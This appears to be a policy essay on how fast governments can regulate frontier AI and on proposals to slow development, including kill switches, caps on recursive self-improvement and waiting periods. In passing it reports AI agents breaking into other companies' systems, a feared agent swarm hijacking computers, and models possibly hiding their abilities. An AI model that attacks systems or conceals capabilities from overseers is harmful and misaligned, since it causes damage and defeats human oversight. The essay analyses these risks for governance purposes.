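Erdil's 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is high enough to pass this test, but Ord's 10% chance of transformative AI within three years is not. If giving a probability instead of naming a year reduced the loss of trust from a fifth to a twentieth, the threshold would fall to about 5% and both forecasts would pass.

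People learn how reliable tornado warnings are from many storms, but they may judge AI forecasters on one famous predicted date. It may also be hard to tell a false alarm from a warning that worked. If companies slow down because of a warning and no disaster follows, many people will conclude that there was never any danger.

The table compares the main costs of each measure in the two cases.

| Measure | Main cost if AI comes early | Main cost if AI comes late |
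|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | False reassurance if audits are shallow or unfinished | Fees and staff time |
| New power stations | More computing power for companies that may need to slow down | Some unused capacity |
| Very strict company security | Slower research, including safety research | Years of slower work, and companies that give up on security |
| Mandatory testing before release | Delay, with little protection from models used only inside companies | Years of friction for developers |
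| Chip export controls | Lost sales and worse relations with China | A stronger Chinese chip industry |
| Defences against misuse | Money spent on projects that may not finish in time | Money, partly recovered through protection from ordinary hackers and epidemics |
| Warnings that name a year | Little, if people act on them | Weaker responses to later warnings |

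## How much governments can do within two years

Several of these measures need a law. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, but the main AI laws so far take one to seven years to go from proposal to full effect. The delay depends heavily on what a law requires. Companies can publish a safety plan within months, but a rule that relies on technical standards or registered auditors has to wait until somebody writes the standards or sets up the register.

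### Five laws and their delays

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws and the slowest. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, gives August 2028 as the date it takes full effect. The American state laws are much narrower. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover only companies that develop the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1405* (2025) creates a state registry of AI auditors.

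| Law | Proposed | Signed or published | First duties | Last duties | Months from proposal to last duties | Months from signing to last duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | July 2024 | February 2025 | August 2028 | 87 | 49 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 22 | 12 |
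| Illinois SB 315 | By June 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 2028 | At least 19 | At least 17 |
| California AB 1405 | February 2025 | September 2026 | December 2027 | December 2027 | 33 | 15 |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* was quick because it mainly makes companies disclose things they already know. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including models they never release. But the assessments are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check them.

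New York will give companies 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but the audits start a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

### What became of the EU's high-risk duties

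The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. They will have to manage risks, check their data and arrange for human oversight. These duties were originally due to begin on August 2, 2026.

The easiest way to comply with the law is to follow official technical standards, because regulators then presume that a system complies. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

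The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council of member governments followed on June 29, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports, five weeks before the original deadline. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) puts the delay for standalone systems at 16 months. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, got a one-year delay, to August 2028.

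The EU took more than three years to agree on the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and about seven months to postpone them. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that these duties are too demanding and criticizes the EU for only delaying them. The EU could postpone them again, since they still depend on unfinished standards.

The postponement mostly delays protections that matter to people who put present harms first. Job applicants and borrowers will wait until December 2027 for them. People worried about an AI takeover are concerned with general-purpose models, and the Act's duties for those models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

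### What would apply in 2027, 2030 and 2038

The next table assumes that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in the middle of one of those years and that nobody changes the laws before then.

| Law | In force by mid-2027 | Added by mid-2030 | Age of the law in mid-2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Bans on some uses, duties for general-purpose models, notice to people that they are dealing with AI | Duties for high-risk systems | 14 years |
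| California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, assessments of internal use, whistleblower protection | Nothing more | Almost 13 years |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing more | 12½ years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties similar to California's | Annual independent audits | 12 years |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing | State registry of AI auditors | Almost 12 years |

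In mid-2027, officials in three American states would know more about the leading companies than they do now, but they would rely on what the companies chose to tell them, because the audits would not have started. None of the state laws in the table would let an official stop a training run or shut down a model. The European Commission can demand that a company withdraw a model from the European market, but an American company could keep using it for its own research.

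Every duty in the table would apply by 2030, and no more are due after that. With a 2038 arrival, the laws' effectiveness would depend on how well they still fit the technology.

Suppose legislators introduced a new bill in January 2027. It would take effect in January 2028 if it moved as fast as SB 53, and in November 2028 if it moved as fast as the RAISE Act. At the AI Act's pace, its first duties would begin in October 2030 and its last in April 2034. All of these dates are too late for a 2027 arrival, but a narrow state law would take effect in time for a 2030 arrival.

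This supports part of the argument that slow lawmaking makes comprehensive statutes nearly worthless on short timelines. Another AI Act, started today, would do nothing about the events Jurkovic fears. But the argument doesn't apply to narrow laws already passed, which exist only because people worked on them in 2024 and 2025, when most forecasts gave later dates.

### California's recommendations of November 18

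California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency 59 days to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. The ideas it had to examine included a "kill switch" for advanced models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, points out that the kill switch proposal revived part of SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024.

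The agency delivered *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* almost on time. Its four expert advisers included Alondra Nelson and Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins who studies how to regulate AI. The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists the main proposals:

- The state would set minimum safety standards, so that companies no longer wrote their own.
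- Independent organisations would test models during training, development and use.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and would need verified plans for shutting down their models.
- In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement.

The last proposal is a reserve power that would let officials impose a cap only if automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom* quotes the agency as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaigners want legislators to impose the cap now, because they think it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

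A reserve power has an advantage on short timelines because legislators do the slow part in advance, and an official can then act within days. But somebody has to notice that the danger has arrived. In a statement in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, says it wants the independent organisations to make this their first task. The state has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for certifying such organisations, which would then have to apply, hire staff and get access to the companies. In mid-2027 California might therefore have the power to impose a cap but no certified organisation to tell it when to use it.

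Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the proposals but noted that the agency left legislators to decide who would choose and pay the independent organisations. A company that could choose its own would have a reason to pick a lenient one.

None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. The San Francisco Focal's *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on November 26 that he was "ready to go" but wanted legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session. In early December he said he planned another executive order, which would let agencies prepare for the new laws before legislators pass them, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature from January.

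When a promised law takes effect depends on how legislators pass it. Under California's constitution, a law from the regular session normally takes effect on January 1 of the following year, so a bill that Becerra signed in 2027 would apply from January 2028. A law from a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends. If legislators finished a special session by the end of January 2027, the law would apply from early May. They could also make a law effective immediately with a two-thirds vote in each house. Most of the AI Futures Project's estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive fall between May 2027 and January 2028.

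*We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* (Ben AI Safety, 2026) sets a goal of that many calls to state legislators by May 1, 2027, about the earliest date at which its author thinks AI could outperform top human experts. The number comes from a general model of how messaging campaigns influence lawmakers, which cannot justify such an exact target. Even if the calls persuaded legislators, they would still have to pass the bill, and without a two-thirds vote it would probably not apply until 2028.

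### What governments can do within months

Executive orders are the fastest general tool. The White House had a framework for testing models about two months after President Trump's June order. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry, to require developers of the largest models to start reporting to the government within 90 days. But President Trump revoked that order less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A new governor could also cancel Newsom's orders, whereas only the legislature could repeal SB 53.

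Governments can also set conditions on what they buy without passing a new law. California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) gave officials 120 days to recommend ways to keep the state from hiring contractors that courts had found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such conditions could help people facing surveillance or discrimination fairly soon, but they give the state less power over an AI developer, which can give up the contract if it dislikes them.

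Governments can act fastest with emergency powers they already have. But legislators wrote most of these powers for fires, wars and epidemics, and an official who ordered a company to shut down a model today might be unable to tell whether the company had complied. That is a good reason to require verified shutdown plans first, as the California agency proposes. Bullock had expected the "kill switch" proposal to be silly but was pleasantly surprised by its detail on how emergency shutdowns should work.

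Outside evaluation is cheap by comparison. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. A government could pay for many such studies at once if it could find people to do them. Britain announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023 and had turned it into the AI Safety Institute by November.

Funding evaluators does not guarantee them access to AI companies. METR had limited access even at Anthropic, as Lorica notes, and another company could have refused to take part. A law could require companies to give access. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, welcomed the California agency's call for mandatory evaluators inside the companies.

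### The federal government and the states

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI safety. In September 2026, Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that members had introduced dozens of bills to regulate the industry or help it grow. Federal politicians have also tried repeatedly to limit what the states can do:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
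|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A moratorium on state AI laws in President Trump's spending package | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order against state AI laws | The state laws stayed in force, because an order cannot repeal them |
| June 2026 | A House draft with a three-year override | House Democrats rejected it |
| September 2026 | A Senate draft that would override state AI laws | Still only a draft |

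Government Technology described the first attempt to override state AI laws while California's experts were publishing the report that led to SB 53. Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* explains that the December order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that it might force AI systems to produce false results. Both 2026 drafts offered something in return for overriding state laws. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the House draft would have written existing federal AI programmes into law. Stan reports that the Senate draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies.

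All the state laws in the first table have survived 18 months of attempts to override them. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith et al., 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, so a federal law before then needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Congress would therefore probably need longer than the twelve months SB 53 took.

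### Britain and China

Britain is putting an international agreement first. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI.

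G20 leaders usually hold their summit near the end of the year, so they would probably not sign a compact before late 2027. G20 declarations do not bind governments, so each country would still have to turn the principles into law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham wants the international principles to come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. If the compact comes in late 2027 and the bill then takes as long as the RAISE Act, British companies would have no new duties until the second half of 2029. An early agreement might still help, because countries that have accepted the same principles can respond faster to an emergency.

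On November 3 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng (2026) reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. China has given no date for either. In 2023 Chinese regulators took about four months to turn draft rules on generative AI into binding interim measures for companies, and they could probably do something similar in 2027 without waiting for the legislature. The government's control over the process makes this speed possible, but it also leaves companies and citizens few ways to challenge a bad rule.

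### Speed against scrutiny

AVERI wants Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, arguing that "Frontier AI is not waiting on the legislative calendar". People who distrust hurried action complain that officials who act quickly escape scrutiny, and that rules written for today's systems soon go out of date.

*AISN #79* reported in August that the White House had kept its testing framework secret, so outsiders cannot judge it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). California's agency worked about as fast and published all 85 pages, which shows that a government can be both quick and open. Publication gave AVERI and the campaigners something specific to praise or attack. Newsom's plan to prepare agencies before the bills pass also keeps some scrutiny, because legislators can still change or reject the rules the agencies are preparing to enforce.

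The evidence that AI laws age badly is strong, and they start to age much sooner than 2038. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council had to add one during the negotiations, in the middle of which ChatGPT appeared. SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months when Newsom asked for a wider definition of the incidents that companies must report, to cover the recent attacks by AI agents. The agency also wants the law to cover any company that spends heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. A company that used its best models only for its own research might sell very little, so a revenue test could miss the very developer that worries people who expect an intelligence explosion.

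Slower drafting would not have prevented these gaps. The EU spent more than three years on its law and still had to amend it before it fully applied. The lawmakers could not have described attacks that had not happened yet. Short laws that governments review every year would probably age better than long ones, whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2038.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a paper led by Scott Singer, treats SB 53 as a first step of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues think the law can ease the evidence dilemma described in the *International AI Safety Report*, because it makes companies disclose evidence about risks, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. They also warn that early choices, such as which companies to cover, will shape for years how California manages risks.

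Events since 2024 suggest that earlier laws help later ones. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) the following June. Legislators based SB 53 on it within months. According to Ziosi and colleagues, SB 53 then inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, and Illinois added audits. When AI agents attacked other companies in 2026, California already had a law to amend and an office that received incident reports, which helps explain why its agency could produce detailed proposals in two months.

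The influence went both ways. New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it cannot have copied the finished law. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 rather than vetoing it, California would already require a way to shut down advanced models. The state is instead starting to discuss such a requirement again two years later.

The state laws may also become the base for a federal one. OpenAI's June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), notes early signs of recursive self-improvement in current systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI wants Congress to copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states. The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body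 that tests advanced models. That body began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and survived the revocation of his executive order, so even a revoked order can leave a useful institution behind.

Copying the state laws would save Congress time, but the override could stop the states from improving them. If Congress adopted today's rules in 2027 and barred the states from acting for three years, California could not correct its definition of an incident until 2030. If AI agents did something before then that none of the three laws covered, only Congress could respond.

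## Slowing development to gain time

Laws and projects that would come too late for 2027 could still be in time if AI development were deliberately slowed. The forecasts for 2027 assume no large slowdown, so a planner also has to judge how likely one is. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past 2027. The overall chance of an SAR in 2027 is then 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

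How much a slowdown changes people's plans depends on its length. If a SAR would otherwise arrive in December 2027, a two-month delay would let a law that takes effect in January 2028 apply first. Someone starting a doctorate would need a delay of several years to finish first. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present a scenario with a delay long enough for that, in which the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They recommend this course but do not predict it.

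*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to hold AI development back when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks safe development also depends on progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk. A slowdown needs all three, because a company that misjudges the risk won't know when to slow down, and extra time achieves little if safety research has stalled.

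### Four ways to slow down

People use the word "pause" for measures that ask very different things of companies and governments.

| Measure | What happens | Who has to act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral pause | One company or country stops developing more capable AI, whatever others do | That company or country | Accepting that rivals may take the lead |
| Conditional pause | One company stops, and starts again if others don't follow | One company, then its rivals | A way to judge whether rivals are following |
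| Speed limit on AI-run research | Companies wait before using each new model to help build the next | Each company, or a regulator | A measure of capability, and inspectors inside the companies |
| International agreement | Countries limit development together | The United States and China at least | A way to detect cheating, and consequences for it |

The newest idea is a speed limit on using AI to develop AI. Companies have used AI for years for mundane tasks such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks that would be dangerous for any company to do, and wants a limit somewhere in between. Under his proposal, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen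 the wait. An official could not enforce this from outside, because the use happens entirely within the company.

An international agreement is the hardest to arrange. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, governments make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to computing power. Separate supplements cover how to verify the deal and what to do about covert projects. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. If the forecasts for 2027 are right, negotiators have much less time than that.

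Some campaigners want governments to go further and ban superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to do this now instead of waiting for another warning.

### What employees and companies proposed in 2026

In July, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a slowdown, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever commented that such a measure would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman,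 chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

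The essay sets out three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as some banks do with their regulators. These outside inspectors would have roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.

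Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous but objected, as Gebru does, to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares while telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly answers this by proposing legislation. He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI-run research and pacing more generally. Under his proposal, the government could block a company from training a model or using it internally. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes that states could also pass stronger rules than the federal ones, and that a company could still be liable for harm even if it followed the rules. If Congress adopted these proposals,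 they would take some of the decisions away from Anthropic.

Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

Anthropic itself will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve later ones, and that period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It also postponed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model before it began, according to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,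 2026).

### OpenAI's limits and how to measure them

On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a limit and raise it only once they had shown adequate safeguards for the next step. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Amodei's waiting period restricts how fast companies improve their models but doesn't limit how capable the models eventually become.

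Any such limit needs a measure that every company can apply. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability for every possible next word. If p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, then:

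perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Companies could agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until they had the matching safeguards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. The measure is attractive because it gives a single number and doesn't depend on which tasks a tester chooses.

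Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, criticised the idea on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way. Kaplan still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

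A limit on the size of training runs has a similar weakness. Kaplan reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so a limit at that level would not have affected them. Better algorithms let companies make more capable models with the same computing power, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit. Companies that agree to slow down may therefore still dispute whether anyone is complying.

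### How much delay the proposals would produce

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects of Anthropic's steps and Amodei's proposed waiting period. The table gives the median estimated delays to a SAR and to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to a SAR | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
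|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for the longer period generously assume that the period applies to every small improvement in a model. The later milestone probably slips further because progress is faster by then, so the same number of days without the newest model means losing more progress. All the figures are uncertain, and they come from a forecasting model that did not predict the speed-up METR found at Anthropic.

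Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though this may be slightly too low. They could both be right, because they are judging different things. Anthropic may lose six weeks in the competition to release its next model, but its researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the training run that starts in January can use those improvements.

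Lifland supports the waiting period but wants much more. The AI Futures Project thinks nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, so making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

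They also disagree with Amodei about the method. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research than block a model whose safeguards are too weak for its capabilities. Officials can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests such a cap would slow companies even though algorithms keep improving.

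### How long a lead lasts

A country that insists on staying ahead can unilaterally delay its own progress by no more than its lead. Estimates of the American lead over China range from about three months to a year. Amodei writes that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Comparisons of public models leave out unreleased systems, so the true lead may be longer. Theft of an American model could make it much shorter.

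If full speed counts as 1 and a complete stop as 0, the number of months for which a country can slow down before its rival draws level is:

months of slowing = lead ÷ (rival's pace − own pace)

| American lead | Full pause, China at full speed | Half speed, China at full speed | Half speed, China at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
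| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |

Twelve months at half speed put a country six months behind schedule, the same delay as a six-month pause. A given lead allows a longer delay only if China slows down too. In the last column, an American lead of six months allows 24 months at half speed, which delays the United States by a year.

China might slow down without any agreement. Amodei backs three bills to tighten chip controls, and Mowshowitz supports them, based on what he knows. If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, slower American progress would also slow theirs. But any estimate of how much China would slow is a guess, and China could respond to the controls by spending more on its own chips.

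Amodei's 60–90-day waiting period would fit within a six-month lead, since it would delay even the later milestone by five months at most. If the lead is only three months, the waiting period would use it up before AI could automate most white-collar work. The extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk would require at least a twelve-month lead, or slower progress in China. None of the estimated leads is long enough for the many years that the AI Futures Project wants. If both countries slowed equally, though, the lead would not shrink, however long the slowdown lasted. In practice, the slowdown could last only as long as each side could tell that the other was complying.

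The table assumes that the United States can use up its whole lead. If it kept two months in reserve, a three-month lead would allow a full pause of only one month. But a government that feared an AI takeover more than coming second could pause for longer than the table shows.

The United States and China have made a small start on cooperation. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline gives officials a way to voice suspicions, but it cannot show whether a data centre is running a forbidden experiment.

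### Whether one company should stop alone

A single company's lead is shorter than its country's. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead to spend on safety. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), Nicholas Decker argues that a pause by the leading companies would be self-defeating. Trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks, because only a company that is ahead has room to take precautions. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says the views are independent.

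Scott Alexander objects to unilateral pauses even though he is much more worried than Decker. He calls the demand for them SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His first choice is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. As a backup, he wants the careful companies to save their joint lead until AI systems are close to superintelligence, because alignment research with those systems should achieve more than the same months spent on today's models. A company that stopped now would use up its lead on weaker systems and might leave the final stage to people who care less about safety.

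In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that Alexander attacks a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped training frontier models and perhaps also stopped smaller-scale capabilities research. It moves the affected staff to alignment or products instead of dismissing them. It defines the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with rivals. It later adapts that definition so others can join, and resumes training if nobody does.

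A conditional pause answers much of the worry about handing the lead to careless rivals, because the company loses only the time before it resumes. But Irving concedes that companies may be less willing to agree to a conditional pause than to a simple one. Managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals are doing, which companies rarely do. A rival might announce a pause while continuing its research in private, or slow down for ordinary commercial reasons.

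If CA23 is right about the lead, both plans may have too little time to work. Irving's company would have less than a month to find out whether others were following before it fell behind, and Alexander's would have the same time for the alignment research that is supposed to make superintelligence safe. A pact among several careful companies would last longer, because it would depend on their joint lead over everyone else.

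Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks Alexander's backup plan amounts to racing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin argues that it has the same logic as openly nationalist calls to win, which is that AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it first. Others can reason the same way about themselves, and if they all do, everyone speeds up. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's answer that he prefers a mutual pause by everyone, including governments, and then a pact among the careful companies. Alexander accepts that the companies might not agree on one.

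Some of this dispute concerns emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that humanity may have to rely on the backup plan and calls this Alexander's best point. But he thinks that reasonable demands for companies to stop probably help even the backup plan, while extreme ones could harm it. Amodei admits that being the leading company lets Anthropic pull others more strongly towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's postponed training run will be a small test of whether other companies follow an example that delays their own work.

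### What the time is for, and whether development would restart

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Amodei writes that studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models give researchers much to study, including how training goes wrong. Extra time would also let the public debate how society should use AI.

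This is a good reason to slow down now rather than earlier, but it could also be a reason to wait a little longer, since next year's models will be even more informative. Alexander's plan to use the lead at the last moment follows the same logic. The plan is risky because the last moment may be hard to recognise, especially if the most capable models can hide their abilities.

A pause might also last much longer than intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. If a pause frightened investors, the money might not return and an "AI winter" would follow. On this view, the present boom may be humanity's best chance to build superintelligence. The post also argues that never building it would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, because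 people would go on dying without the benefits it could bring.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk that a halt in AI development would last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. Grace also considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little.

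Falling computing prices support Grace's side of this argument. Suppose investment collapses completely but the price of computing still halves every two years. A training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $310 million in ten years, even without better algorithms, and many more companies could afford it. A pause of a few years might still ruin some investors, and people who die in the meantime would lose whatever AI might have done for them. A speed limit would do less damage, since companies could keep selling the models they already have.

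Falling costs would also make an agreement that lasted until 2040 harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller data centres. Toner's point about keeping dangerous models from spreading applies to such an agreement as well.
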